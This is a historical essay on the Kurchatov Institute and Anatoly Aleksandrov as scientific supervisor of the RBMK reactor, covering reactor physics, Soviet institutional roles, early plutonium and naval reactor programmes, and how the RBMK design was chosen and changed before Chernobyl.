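# The Kurchatov Institute and Anatoly Aleksandrov as scientific supervisor of the RBMK reactor

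## The RBMK reactor and the organisations that built it

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the reactor of Unit 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine ran out of control and exploded during a test of the station's emergency power supply. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type. The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow was responsible for the physics of the RBMK as its "scientific supervisor" (*nauchny rukovoditel*). The institute had also approved the unit's safety report, so the accident raised questions about the institute's work as well as the operators' conduct.

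### Chain reaction, reactivity and beta

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus splits and releases heat and two or three neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while the rest escape or are absorbed by the surrounding material. When each split causes on average exactly one more, the chain reaction runs at a constant rate and engineers call the reactor critical. The European Nuclear Society defines reactivity as a measure of a reactor's deviation from that state. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Engineers write reactivity as a fraction, so at a reactivity of 0.001 each generation of neutrons is about 0.1 per cent larger than the one before.

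In a graphite reactor a neutron generation lasts only about a thousandth of a second, so even a small excess of reactivity would raise power very quickly if all the neutrons were released at once. Control is possible because a small share arrives late. Most neutrons are released at the instant a nucleus splits (prompt neutrons), but somewhat under one per cent, a share called beta, come from the fragments about ten seconds later on average (delayed neutrons). Lecture notes on nuceng.ca (2004), a Canadian nuclear-engineering site, include a worked example. With a reactivity of 0.0005 and prompt neutrons alone, power would rise by about 15,000 per cent in ten seconds. With the delayed neutrons included it rises by 6 per cent, slowly enough for an ordinary control system to follow.

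If reactivity is below beta, the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the reaction by themselves, so its growth depends on the delayed neutrons. At one beta the prompt neutrons are enough, and from that point power can climb as fast as the prompt generation time allows. *Reactor Kinetics Summary*, a US Department of Energy training text, calls this state "prompt critical". Because of this threshold, reactor physicists often measure reactivity in units of beta.

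A short calculation shows the difference. A demonstration in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture uses round values of 0.006 for beta (β), 0.001 seconds for the neutron generation time (Λ), and 0.1 per second for the decay rate (λ) of the fragments that emit the delayed neutrons. Suppose reactivity (ρ) suddenly rises from zero.

- To half a beta, 0.003. Power roughly doubles in the first second as the prompt neutrons multiply up to a new balance. After that it grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, every (β − ρ)/(λρ) = 0.003/(0.1 × 0.003) = 10 seconds or so.
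- To two beta, 0.012. Power grows by the same factor every Λ/(ρ − β) = 0.001/0.006 seconds, about a sixth of a second.

One second after the change, power has doubled in the first case and risen to more than 800 times its starting level in the second, although the reactivity there is only four times larger. The calculation leaves out the heating of the fuel, which in a real reactor reduces the reactivity, so the 800 is not a forecast. But an operator or a machine can control the first rise, while no mechanical device is fast enough to stop the second. According to nuceng.ca's *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a textbook on the Canadian reactor type, a prompt-critical rise made the Chernobyl core explode.

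Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which contain boron, a strong absorber of neutrons. Pushing a rod into the core lowers reactivity and pulling it out raises it. In an emergency shutdown, or scram, the rods go in together to stop the chain reaction. The control system can trigger a scram automatically, and at Chernobyl the operators could also trigger one with a button marked AZ-5.

### The RBMK-1000

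RBMK is the Russian abbreviation for "high-power channel-type reactor". The RBMK-1000 produced 1,000 megawatts of electricity from 3,200 megawatts of heat. Its core was an upright cylinder of graphite blocks, 7 m high and 11.8 m across. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, gives these dimensions. It was the second report on the disaster by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group. The graphite served as the moderator, which slowed the neutrons down. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones.

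About 1,660 vertical pressure tubes ran through the graphite, each 8 cm wide inside and filled with rods of slightly enriched uranium. Pumps drove water up the tubes. According to Malko's *The Chernobyl Reactor*, the water entered at 270 °C, began to boil about 2.5 m above the inlet, and left the core as a mixture containing about 14.5 per cent steam by weight. Large drums separated the steam, which went straight to two turbines and came back as water. Fifteen RBMKs were running in April 1986, all in the Soviet Union and four of them at Chernobyl.

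Staff could refuel the RBMK without stopping it. Because the core produced little heat for its volume, the reactor could withstand a loss of electricity for up to an hour with no expected damage, according to PNNL, a US government laboratory. But its size made it awkward to control. The chain reaction in one region had little influence on distant regions, and the IAEA's advisory group compared controlling the reactor to running several independent reactors in one vessel. Malko cites an estimate that a group of only 15 to 20 fuel channels with no absorber among them could go critical on its own. Below a tenth of full power, the operators also lost the automatic system that used detectors inside the core and had to rely largely on detectors outside it.

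Boiling was the other difficulty. Steam bubbles in the cooling water are called voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity when more of the water turns to steam. According to Energy Education, an online reference work, it is negative in most Western reactors, because the cooling water also slows the neutrons and losing it weakens the reaction. In an RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons and the water mainly absorbed them. Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs far fewer neutrons, so boiling could add reactivity, which would raise the power and produce still more steam.

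The void coefficient changed as the fuel burned. A freshly loaded core contained some 240 additional absorbers, and its void coefficient was negative. As the staff took the absorbers out and the fuel burned, the coefficient became positive, until losing all the water would have added several beta of reactivity, well into the range of the second case above. Other effects, chiefly the heating of the fuel, lowered reactivity as power rose. In normal running they outweighed the effect of the steam, so a rise in power still lowered reactivity overall. On the night of the accident, the effect of the steam was larger.

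The number of rods in the core, which the operating reactivity margin measures, also affected the coefficient. The IAEA report defines this margin as the extra reactivity that would appear if the operators withdrew every control and safety rod, expressed as a number of standard rods. A rod halfway in counts as part of a rod. A margin of 30 means that plenty of absorber remains in the core, while a margin of 5 means that nearly all the rods are out.

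Operators could reach a low margin without intending to. After a cut in power, xenon-135, a neutron-absorbing product of the chain reaction, builds up in the fuel, and the operators have to pull rods out to keep the reactor going. The Chernobyl operating rules required a margin of 26 to 30 rods in steady operation at full power. Operating below 26 needed the chief engineer's permission, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down at once.

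Operators treated the reactivity margin as a matter of control, because with few rods in the core they could do little to even out the power. The IAEA's advisory group judged that they did not know it also affected safety. The void coefficient became more strongly positive as the number of rods in the core fell. Rods parked at the top also had to travel some way before they absorbed much and, because of a design fault, could at first add reactivity (the "positive scram effect"). The computer that calculated the margin took 10 to 15 minutes each time, its equipment stood about 50 m from the control desk, and the result could not trigger an automatic shutdown.

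The shutdown system was also slow. Each rod moved through a narrow, water-filled channel that damped its fall, and full insertion from the top took 18 seconds. In 1986 Soviet experts conceded to the IAEA that the rods moved comparatively slowly but argued that their large number (211 in Unit 4) made up for it. Many rods each moving a little can remove enough reactivity in time during a half-beta rise, but not when power multiplies several times a second. Engineers later gave the remaining RBMKs a separate set of 24 fast rods that enter the core in about 2.5 seconds.

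The RBMK had no full containment building, the shell of steel and concrete that surrounds most power reactors elsewhere. Its builders instead enclosed parts of the cooling circuit in separate strong compartments. The space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst pressure tubes at once. If more tubes burst, the pressure could lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate above the core, and the plate would tear the remaining tubes apart as it rose. This happened at Chernobyl's Unit 4, and radioactive material escaped for about ten days.

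The Steinberg commission, the Soviet safety inspectorate's inquiry of 1990 to 1991 under Nikolai Steinberg, declined to say that a full containment would have markedly reduced the consequences of the Chernobyl accident, because nobody had done serious research on the question. The IAEA report reproduces the commission's findings in translation.

### Who did what

Three men appear repeatedly in the history of these decisions. Anatoly Aleksandrov directed the Kurchatov Institute and, from 1975 to 1986, was also president of the Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific body. Nikolai Dollezhal headed NIKIET, the institute that designed the reactor. Valery Legasov, also of the Kurchatov Institute, reached Chernobyl on the evening after the explosion as a member of the first government commission. In slides on the accident, Malík calls Aleksandrov "scientific advisor", but this translation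 is too weak because the holder of the post had to approve the safety report.

A government decree of September 1966 divided the work on the RBMK programme between two ministries, and each relied on specialist institutes.

| Role | Body | What it did for the RBMK |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific supervisor | Kurchatov Institute (Aleksandrov) | Answered for the reactor's physics; approved the safety report |
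| Chief designer | NIKIET (Dollezhal) | Designed the reactor and its control rods; approved the safety report |
| General designer | Gidroproekt | Designed the station around the reactor; compiled the safety report for Units 3 and 4 |
| Ministry responsible for the reactor | Minsredmash, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also ran the nuclear weapons complex | Took charge of the reactor's design, research and start-up; supplied the fuel |
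| Ministry responsible for the stations | Ministry of Power | Took charge of the stations' overall design and construction; operated them |
| Inspectorate | State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety | Checked designs against the safety rules; approved the safety report in 1975 |

The English names vary. In the IAEA's translation the scientific supervisor is the "Scientific Manager", the chief designer is the "Chief Design Engineer" and Minsredmash is the "Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery".

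The Kurchatov Institute kept its role as scientific supervisor after the design was finished. In 1982 it issued the standard operating procedures for stations with RBMK-1000 reactors. A station needed the agreement of both the institute and the chief designer to tighten its own rules for keeping the power evenly distributed. The institute also gave the chief designer its methods for calculating how neutrons behave in the core. V. P. Volkov, who led the institute's RBMK safety group, wrote in 1987 that those methods were wrong. Errors in them could therefore pass into the chief designer's safety analysis and then into the operating rules.

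According to the Steinberg commission, a station could make no major decision without clearance from the scientific supervisor, the chief designer, the general designer and the inspectorate, yet the first three bore no responsibility for the consequences. Each body was responsible for its own part of the work, and nobody was responsible for the safety of the running plant. The commission was not neutral, since it reported to the successor of the inspectorate that had approved the design, but it called the regulators just as lax as the designers. The director general of the IAEA, who was outside the Soviet system, also named "a lack of clear lines of responsibility" among the critical factors behind the accident.

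The inspectorate was the only body whose sole task was to check the others. The commission's report is inconsistent about the inspectorate's history. One passage describes it as a division of Minsredmash until 1984, while another dates its creation to only three years before the accident. According to both passages, it was not independent. By the first account, it belonged to the ministry in charge of the reactor's design when it approved the safety report for Unit 4 in 1975.

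## How the post of scientific supervisor arose, 1943 to 1965

The post of scientific supervisor began as one man's job in the Soviet atomic bomb project. The Kurchatov Institute's slides *Scientific Supervision of the Creation of Nuclear Power Plants from the First Submarine to the Fourth Generation* trace it to 11 February 1943, when Stalin's State Defence Committee ordered work on a nuclear weapon. The physicist Igor Kurchatov became the project's scientific supervisor, and in April the Academy of Sciences set up Laboratory No. 2 for him, which later became the Kurchatov Institute.

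Much of the published history comes from people with a stake in it. Gagarinsky worked under Aleksandrov for many years and advises the institute's director. His article, *From the Pleiad of Titans of the Atomic Age* (2023), opens with a foreword by the heads of the institute and of the Academy, who call Aleksandrov's guilt for Chernobyl imaginary. The institute helped to pay for Bodrikhin's biography of Aleksandrov (2018). Both works are useful for dates, appointments and Aleksandrov's own recollections, but they were written to honour him and say little about accidents.

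### Kurchatov at the first plutonium reactor

In August 1945 the government put the bomb project under a Special Committee chaired by Lavrenty Beria, Stalin's security chief. Kurchatov sat on the committee and was responsible for the science, while a separate directorate, the forerunner of Minsredmash, managed the plants.

The bomb needed plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Kurchatov's laboratory started a small experimental reactor of uranium and graphite in December 1946. The first full-size one, reactor A, was built at Plant 817, a closed site in the Urals. *The Tragedy of I. V. Kurchatov* (Brokhovich, 1997) describes its start-up from inside the plant. Stalin wanted the reactor by 7 November 1947. As the schedule slipped, the head of construction and two successive plant directors lost their posts.

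In early June 1948 the plant's director, its chief engineer and Kurchatov accepted the reactor for fuel loading before the paperwork was complete. From then on, Brokhovich writes, Kurchatov was wholly responsible for the start-up. The reactor reached its full 100 megawatts on the evening of 19 June, but the staff had to shut it down the next day because fuel in one channel had lost its cooling, overheated and fused with its aluminium tube and the surrounding graphite. They tried to push the mass out with jacks, drill through it and finally melt it by raising the power, but nothing worked. Nobody knew whether the graphite would burn if the reactor kept running.

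Kurchatov decided to run Reactor A at full power with the blocked channel still inside, relying on the water in the neighbouring channels to remove the heat. The graphite did not catch fire. A second channel fused in July, and by August 1949 the reactor was running with five channels that the staff had only partly cleared. The engineers only then found the main cause, valves left open in the water supply, which Brokhovich blames on the designers. The reactor had meanwhile made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb, which the military tested on 29 August.

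Brokhovich wrote almost fifty years later, and some of his dates cannot be right, since he puts the decision to run with a blocked channel a week before the first start-up. But his account shows how much a supervisor could decide and under what pressure. Kurchatov reported to Beria daily, and Brokhovich thought Kurchatov might have lost his life over a failure.

He had much less influence over the pace of production. The neighbouring plant that extracted plutonium from the spent fuel poured radioactive waste into open water and badly overexposed its workers. According to Brokhovich, 75 per cent of its operating and repair staff had temporarily left their posts for medical reasons by 1952. In February 1952 a commission proposed stopping the discharges and reducing the exposure. Kurchatov and Aleksandrov agreed to its memorandum, but the plant could not carry out many of the measures. Brokhovich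 writes that these problems troubled Kurchatov deeply, but that he could do nothing while the government kept forcing up output.

### Aleksandrov takes over the reactors

Anatoly Aleksandrov, born in 1903, had known Kurchatov since 1930. Kurchatov brought him into the project in 1943. Aleksandrov recalled asking not to work directly on the bomb and to have a month's holiday every year. Kurchatov agreed. Aleksandrov first worked on separating uranium isotopes by thermal diffusion, a method that turned out to need far too much energy, and then moved to the plutonium reactors.

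His appointments, as Gagarinsky and Bodrikhin date them, accumulated quickly.

| Year | Post |
|---|---|
| 1946 | Director of the Institute for Physical Problems in Moscow |
| 1948 | Deputy head of Laboratory No. 2; scientific supervisor of the plutonium production reactors |
| 1949 | Scientific supervisor of the laboratory's work on ship reactors |
| 1952 | Scientific supervisor of the first nuclear submarine |
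| 1953 or soon after | Scientific supervisor of the first nuclear icebreaker |
| 1955 | Deputy head of Kurchatov's laboratory |
| 1960 | Director of the institute, after Kurchatov's death |

Between 1948 and 1965 the Soviet Union built 13 graphite production reactors at three closed cities, Chelyabinsk-40, Tomsk-7 and Krasnoyarsk-26. Kurchatov started the first, and Aleksandrov supervised the development of the rest. Five of the reactors also supplied heat and electricity to Tomsk-7 and Krasnoyarsk-26. In some years the industry started two new reactors, so it could apply the lessons of one to the next within months.

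Across these projects and the naval ones, a supervisor's work on a reactor went roughly as follows.

1. He proposed a concept. In November 1949 the project's scientific and technical council considered his colleagues' outline of a ship reactor in three versions, with water, gas or liquid metal as the coolant.
2. His physicists worked through the variants and their calculations. For the first submarine they considered about two dozen reactors.
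3. He reviewed the designer's drawings and the reasoning behind them.
4. He or his deputies directed the start-up, when the staff first brought the reactor to power and compared its behaviour with the calculations.
5. He advised the government on whether to build more, and dealt with the faults that appeared in service.

Kurchatov and Aleksandrov did this work differently. Brokhovich describes Kurchatov as keeping to the largest questions, handing the rest to specialists and holding them to a deadline. Kurchatov used to tease Aleksandrov for fussing over "bolts and nuts". Viktor Sidorenko, a leading Soviet reactor specialist whom Gagarinsky quotes, describes the same habit with more admiration. He says Aleksandrov approved work only after personally following every line of the drawing and every step of the argument. Aleksandrov's approval therefore meant a great deal, provided he had time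 to read everything.

### What a supervisor could order, veto or recommend

Senior government leaders made these appointments one at a time. According to Lobner's chronology of the institute, Stalin named Aleksandrov supervisor of the submarine in September 1952. Later Yefim Slavsky, the minister in charge of Minsredmash, named him supervisor of the country's main power reactors, including the RBMK. Gagarinsky lists decrees and appointments in detail but cites no statute that defined the post's duties or powers, so the evidence for them is what supervisors did.

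The supervisor could give orders on technical matters at a reactor, as Kurchatov did in 1948. He could also in effect veto a design by withholding his approval. Gagarinsky gives no case in which Aleksandrov refused a project that the government wanted, so it is hard to know how strong the veto was. The lack of examples may simply reflect the kind of article Gagarinsky wrote, or the secrecy of the files.

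A scientific supervisor could only recommend what the country should build. Aleksandrov's group designed a small submarine reactor in about 1948, but the government forbade them to continue because the bomb had priority. In 1959 the head of Gosplan, the state planning committee, proposed cutting the civil reactor programme almost to nothing. Kurchatov and Aleksandrov could not overrule him, so they wrote letters, usually signed by both. In June they appealed to Alexei Kosygin, a senior member of the government, arguing that work on the Novovoronezh station had gone too far to stop, and the appeal succeeded. In 1971 the government set up an interdepartmental council on nuclear power stations with Aleksandrov as chairman. Unlike a supervisor's recommendations, the council's decisions were binding on every ministry.

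The post had no statute, so its authority depended heavily on the man who held it and on his friends. Aleksandrov had worked since 1946 with Slavsky, who was chief engineer at Plant 817 when Kurchatov started reactor A. On the submarine, Aleksandrov's responsibilities spread from the reactor to the weapons, the sonar, the hull and the design of the crew's cabins.

Accountability was just as informal. Kurchatov knew that Beria could have him shot. The Steinberg commission found that by the time of the RBMK, the supervisor no longer answered for the consequences.

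### The first nuclear submarine

The United States ordered the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, in August 1951, according to the Naval Submarine League's *First Soviet Nuclear Submarine*. In July 1952 Kurchatov, Aleksandrov and Dollezhal, the future designer of the RBMK, asked the Soviet government for permission to build one. The government agreed and set up two groups in Moscow. According to NIKIET's *The First Domestic Nuclear Steam Plant for the First Soviet Nuclear Submarine* (2023), the naval architect Vladimir Peregudov designed the ship and Dollezhal designed the power plant. Aleksandrov supervised the work on both.

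Aleksandrov was in hospital with a gunshot injury he had caused himself when Kurchatov brought him the news that autumn. He recalled that work began with great impudence. Secrecy rules forbade the physicists to tell Peregudov's shipbuilders anything about the reactor, and the physicists had not yet chosen one, so the two sides agreed to leave a blank space on the drawing. Aleksandrov's group promised that whatever went there would have a stated weight and centre of gravity, with one or two steam pipes coming out for the shipbuilders to connect to the turbines.

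The arrangement let work on the hull and the reactor proceed together, but the physicists had to meet a weight limit they had set before knowing what they would build. They settled on a reactor with highly enriched uranium fuel, in which ordinary water slowed the neutrons. Pumps sent this water under pressure through the reactor and then through steam generators, where its heat boiled a separate supply of water. Only steam from this second supply went to the turbines, so it stayed free of radioactive contamination as long as the steam generator tubes did not leak.

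The ship's purpose changed during the work. *Naval History*, a magazine of the US Naval Institute, notes that the designers first meant K-3 to carry a single torpedo, the T-15. According to Gagarinsky, the torpedo was to be 1,550 mm across and carry a thermonuclear charge for use against enemy coasts. The final version of the ship had torpedoes for use against ships. Builders laid the keel in September 1955 and launched K-3 in August 1957. Its reactor first produced steam in April 1958, and the boat first moved under nuclear power on 4 July 1958, about three and a half years after *Nautilus*.

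While the first boat was still under construction, officials asked Aleksandrov whether they could build a whole series. In his recollection, which Gagarinsky quotes from a 2002 book, he warned them that nobody had experience of running the plant. He was convinced that some parts would turn out badly and need replacing but that the basic design would last, and so, he concluded, "there is no risk in building a series". The shipyards went ahead, and within a year of K-3's launch there were four boats.

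Aleksandrov's reasoning makes sense if "risk" meant that the state would spend a fortune on boats and then have to scrap them. The state could avoid that if the basic design was sound and the yards could replace whatever failed. A sailor would have thought of the danger to the crew, since a leaking steam generator could let radioactive water from the reactor into the steam system, inside the hull where they lived. Aleksandrov expected faults but did not know where they would be, so the same answer in which he said there was no risk also implied some danger to the crews.

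The first-generation steam generators were unreliable, and the reactors had so little spare fuel capacity that the navy had to refuel them often. Gagarinsky reports that the designers had removed the main defects by the mid-1960s. The yards had built 55 first-generation boats by the end of that decade, and later generations also used pressurised water, so Aleksandrov was right about the basic design. Gagarinsky does not give the number of leaks or the radiation doses to the crews. *Leninsky Komsomol Will Sail to Kronstadt* (2021), a report by the Polish defence publisher Altair, mentions K-3's many breakdowns and radioactive leaks.

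Aleksandrov told the story after he knew that the submarines had succeeded, and he may have made his forecast neater than it was at the time. But he was open about how they had worked. He considered it extremely important that the government let him, Kurchatov and a few senior officials send a design to industry before the experiments were finished, based only on the results they expected.

### Why this worked for weapons

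A programme run on conviction needed the resources to correct its mistakes, and the bomb project had almost unlimited support. The physicist Sivintsev, who met Kurchatov in 1948, remembered a joke that if the project needed pigeon's milk in the evening, a whole tank of it would arrive the next morning. (In Russian, "pigeon's milk" is a byword for something unobtainable.) When a tube corroded or a steam generator failed, the factories made another. The few decision-makers also worked closely together, so a supervisor could take a problem straight to someone with the power to act.

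The United States had the bomb from 1945 and a nuclear submarine from the mid-1950s, and the Soviet leadership also saw danger in each year it went without its own. Even a submarine that needed frequent repairs was better than none. A power station is less urgent, because a country can burn coal for another year while engineers test a prototype.

The method also depended on people who knew the machines well. Kurchatov and the plant's managers spent much of 1948 in the reactor hall or the control room, and the physicists who had chosen a reactor's design were on hand when it malfunctioned. Crews for the new submarines trained on the small reactor at Obninsk, the Soviet Union's first nuclear power station, and the submarine programme had a prototype on land. Aleksandrov could accept hidden faults in a plant partly because he expected skilled people to be watching when the faults appeared.

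Secrecy protected the supervisors from criticism, because few people were allowed to know enough to check them. When reactor A failed, the men in charge answered to Beria and Stalin but not to the public or to any independent inspector, and the people living downstream of Plant 817 had no say. Secrecy also kept useful knowledge from people working on the project. Brokhovich, who headed the equipment department in the plant's construction office, did not know what the plant was for.

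The government accepted that the work would cause injuries and contamination. Early in 1949, when reactor A ran short of fresh fuel, workers pulled out irradiated fuel slugs by hand with suction cups and clamps on strings, carried them from the building in buckets of water, and sorted them for reuse. Brokhovich calls the exposure "wildly" high. The plant paid by the piece, so the men who removed the most fuel earned the most and received the largest doses.

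Aleksandrov was more open about danger when he spoke of the icebreaker *Lenin*, which entered service in December 1959. Foreign specialists were surprised by the decision to build its reactors without first testing a prototype on land. He answered that the ship had three reactors and could get out of the ice if one failed. He added that there was some risk, of course, but without risk a man could not even get married. As with the submarines, he was judging whether the ship would still work after a fault. *Lenin* served for 30 years and led about 4,000 ships through the ice, which strongly supported his judgement, but its record did not show what would happen if a reactor failed in a way that a spare could not compensate for.

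### From ships to power stations

Aleksandrov's department began proposing power-station versions of the submarine's water-cooled reactor in 1954. The design became the VVER, one of the two main Soviet power reactors along with the RBMK. When Kurchatov died in February 1960, Aleksandrov took over the institute and the chair of the industry's scientific and technical council. The first VVER, at Novovoronezh, started in 1964 under his supervision.

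Secrecy rules kept the naval records from the men at Novovoronezh, and according to Gagarinsky, Aleksandrov's recommendations were often the only way for submarine experience to reach civilian engineers. The institute partly got round these rules by sending four of its civilian specialists to train as reactor operators on the submarine's land prototype. The four then joined the first group of supervisors for the start-up at Novovoronezh.

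A few such arrangements could be enough for one station. But by the early 1960s Aleksandrov was responsible for the production reactors, a growing submarine fleet, the icebreakers and the first power stations, and he could no longer follow every drawing in detail. In the passage that Gagarinsky quotes, Sidorenko writes that Aleksandrov understood the need for a "system" that would check the work as responsibly as he had, but found it hard to believe in one. Such a system did develop around him. He worried about how well it worked, and Sidorenko thought that later events largely justified this worry.

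## How the RBMK was chosen, changed and approved, 1965 to 1975

By the early 1960s Soviet engineers could base large power stations on either the graphite reactors that made plutonium or the submarine reactors, which had led to the VVER at Novovoronezh. A VVER needs a steel pressure vessel big enough to hold the whole core. According to Gagarinsky, the country lacked the factory capacity to mass-produce the largest transportable vessels, or the heavy steam generators that went with them.

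Before 1965 S. M. Feinberg, a professor at the Kurchatov Institute, proposed a way around the shortage, with Aleksandrov taking part. His reactor had separate tubes instead of a vessel, so factories could make many small parts rather than one huge one. The institute developed the concept with NIKIET.

The officials who made the decision also cared a great deal about plutonium. Fuel used to make weapons plutonium has to leave the core after a short time, so a reactor that can be refuelled while running suits this purpose. Gagarinsky notes that the Soviet Union never used the RBMK in this way.

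### A series without a prototype

On 29 September 1966 the Council of Ministers, the Soviet government, approved a plan for 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear power stations, with eight RBMK-1000 reactors supplying 8 gigawatts. The plan ran to 1977 according to the Steinberg commission, whose report the IAEA published, and to 1975 according to Gagarinsky. The first station was to be at Leningrad. Minsredmash's duties under the decree included bringing each reactor's behaviour at start-up into line with its design values.

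At that point the RBMK existed only as a draft design from 1965. The most similar civilian reactors were two graphite reactors at Beloyarsk, of 100 and 200 megawatts, and the larger one did not start until 1967. According to *Design and development*, an entry in the French engineering encyclopaedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur, the designers derived the RBMK directly from the military reactors by increasing the number of channels to around 1,700.

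Gagarinsky calls the RBMK the first powerful Soviet reactor to go into series production without a small prototype or preliminary physical modelling. He adds that the haste led to design errors, and that later modernisation could not remove all of them. His criticism carries more weight because he admires Aleksandrov. The RBMK programme's only equivalent to the submarine programme's land-based prototype was the Leningrad plant, and the government had ordered the rest of the series before that plant was running.

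In October 1967 Minsredmash's scientific and technical council approved NIKIET's technical design for the Leningrad plant, drawn up on the ministry's instructions. If this was the council that Aleksandrov had begun chairing in 1960, and he was still its chair, he presided over the approval of a reactor that his own institute had proposed.

At least one scientist at the Kurchatov Institute may have warned during development that the positive void coefficient made the RBMK too dangerous. SuperSummary, a study guide to Adam Higginbotham's book on the accident, says this happened and that the scientist's superiors dismissed the warning, but a study guide is weak evidence for a private dispute inside a secret institute. The Steinberg commission found that the designers expected the coefficient to be strongly positive once the reactor had settled into regular refuelling, so a scientist could have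 raised the objection at the time.

### Whose reactor it was

*The elder of Russian academicians* (Ulasevich and Zhirnov, 1999), a tribute to Dollezhal, credits him with leading the RBMK's development as its chief designer. Gagarinsky credits Feinberg and Aleksandrov with the concept. The two claims are compatible because a physicist can propose a type of reactor that an engineer then designs, and the official posts reflected this division. Both sources are tributes, and each emphasises the man it honours.

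A more specific but unconfirmed story is that Aleksandrov held a secret invention certificate for the RBMK. A limited search found no primary or scholarly source for it. A Soviet invention certificate named the inventor, while the state kept the right to use the invention. If the story is true, Aleksandrov was the reactor's official inventor as well as the head of the body that judged its physics.

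If Gagarinsky is right about where the concept came from, the Kurchatov Institute was judging a reactor that its own staff had proposed, whether or not Aleksandrov had a certificate for it.

### Why Chernobyl received the RBMK

The planners chose the site before they chose the reactor. They had considered Ladyzhino, in the Vinnitsa province of Ukraine, and Kopachi, in the Kiev province. On 4 March 1966 the Ukrainian government chose Ladyzhino for a fossil-fuel power station, and eleven days later the Ministry of Power approved Kopachi for the nuclear plant. In January 1967 the Ukrainian planners named it the Chernobyl nuclear power plant.

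The Urals branch of a state design institute, Teploelektroproekt, then prepared specifications for a station of 2,000 megawatts, with a choice of three reactors:

- the RBMK-1000;
- the RK-1000, a graphite reactor with gas as its coolant;
- the VVER-1000, a pressurised-water reactor in a large steel vessel.

The specifications rated the RBMK worst of the three on engineering and economic factors, but best on its state of development and the availability of equipment. The Ministry of Power approved the document on 29 September 1967, shortly before Minsredmash's council approved the RBMK's technical design.

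In September 1968 the Ministry of Power and Minsredmash chose the gas-cooled reactor. On 19 June 1969 they switched to the RBMK because its equipment was easier to obtain. The commission describes the comparison in a few sentences and gives no figures, so we cannot tell how far behind the RBMK was. Its summary does not list safety separately, though the designers may have counted it among the engineering factors.

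The ministries made this choice nine months before construction of the first RBMK began. According to Malko, construction started at Leningrad in March 1970 and on Chernobyl's Unit 1 in June 1972. Leningrad's first reactor started up in 1973 and entered commercial service in November 1974. By January 1974, the two ministries had already decided to build Units 3 and 4 at Chernobyl and another RBMK station at Smolensk.

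The plutonium industry had applied the lessons of one reactor to the next, but nobody revised the RBMK's 1967 technical design for any later unit. Malko describes all the RBMKs as practically copies of the first. A station could receive new equipment, but every unit would repeat any mistake in the basic design.

### How the shutdown system shrank

Soviet engineers first produced a draft design that set out the concept, then a technical design that fixed it for approval, and finally a working design that gave the factories their drawings. The Steinberg commission traced the RBMK's control and shutdown rods through these stages. The right-hand column below gives the number of rods multiplied by the length of the absorber in each.

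| Design | Rods | Length of absorber in each rod | Emergency rods | Absorber in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, 1965 | 212 | 7 m | 68 | 1,484 m |
| Technical design, approved in 1967 | 179 | 6 m in 146 rods, 5 m in 12, 3 m in 21 | 20 | 999 m |
| Working design, first-generation units | 179 | 5 m, but 3.5 m in 21 short rods | 21 | about 864 m |
| Second-generation units, including Chernobyl 3 and 4 | 211 | 5 m, but 3.5 m in 24 short rods | 24 | about 1,019 m |

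The first RBMKs thus had about 40 per cent less absorber than the draft. The totals are only a rough guide, since a rod's effect depends on where it is in the core and what is around it. Malko gives slightly different lengths, 5.12 m for the ordinary rods and 3.05 m for the short ones, but these hardly change the totals.

The designers of the second-generation units restored the number of rods but not their length. According to Malko, a first-generation reactor had 1,693 fuel channels and 179 rod channels, and a second-generation one had 1,661 and 211. Both add up to 1,872, so the designers put the 32 extra rods in positions that would otherwise have held fuel. The commission says they did this "without any change in design".

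The length of the absorber mattered because the core was 7 m high. A fully inserted rod with 5 m of absorber left 2 m of its channel uncovered. According to data the commission cites, a layer of the core 0.7 to 2.0 m high, depending on the state of the reactor, could go critical by itself. The commission concluded that the rods could not prevent a chain reaction from continuing in part of the core.

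Most rods also carried a length of graphite, called a displacer, below the absorber. It kept water out of the channel when the rod was up, which saved fuel because graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water. In the draft, the displacer was 7 m long and filled the whole height of the core, so a fully raised rod would have had no column of water below its displacer to push out. In the reactors as built, the displacer was 4.5 m long, which left 1.25 m of water above it and 1.25 m below. When a fully raised rod came down, its displacer pushed out the lower column of water, which caused the positive scram effect.

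The cut in emergency rods from 68 to about 20 was less serious than it looks. All the rods moved at the same slow speed, and staff could easily switch a rod between emergency and ordinary control use, so the commission called the distinction "notional". A full scram also inserted the ordinary rods. However, the design documents contained no calculation of how fast the emergency rods needed to move.

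NIKIET's engineers argued in their design documents for the control system that an RBMK would supply too much of its grid's electricity to be shut down abruptly at every alarm. For most faults, the system would therefore lower the power in a controlled way, far enough to deal with the fault but, if possible, leaving enough to run the station itself. All the rods would drop only if the station lost its entire electricity supply.

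The argument had some basis, since losing a very large station can bring down a grid, and a reactor's pumps also need electricity. But the commission objected that the designers had judged an emergency system by how well it served the grid, when its purpose was to keep the reactor safe.

Economy also influenced the fuel. The technical design reduced the uranium enrichment from the draft's 2 per cent to 1.8 per cent. The designers wanted to leave fuel in the reactor for as long as possible, and the commission blamed this aim for the high positive void coefficient. From 1976 the industry went back to 2 per cent to make the reactors more stable.

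### The rules of 1973 and 1974

The General Safety Provisions of 1973 and the Nuclear Safety Regulations of 1974 came into force when the technical design was about six years old. The organisation that had approved the Provisions was to decide case by case how much of them applied to new stations with RBMK-1000 reactors, and it could have exempted the RBMK. But a resolution of 2 July 1975 on the new units at Kursk and Chernobyl required the designers to observe the rules in force.

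The rules did not ban a reactor like the RBMK. They called it desirable that the power coefficient, which measures how a rise in power changes reactivity, should not be positive in any operating condition. If it was positive in any condition, the designers had to guarantee safety and prove it explicitly for steady running, changes in power and emergencies.

For other departures the procedure worked as follows.

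1. The designers wrote a technical safety report, with a separate part on nuclear safety.
2. In that part they listed every violation of the regulations.
3. The State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety had to authorise each violation at the technical design stage, before construction.

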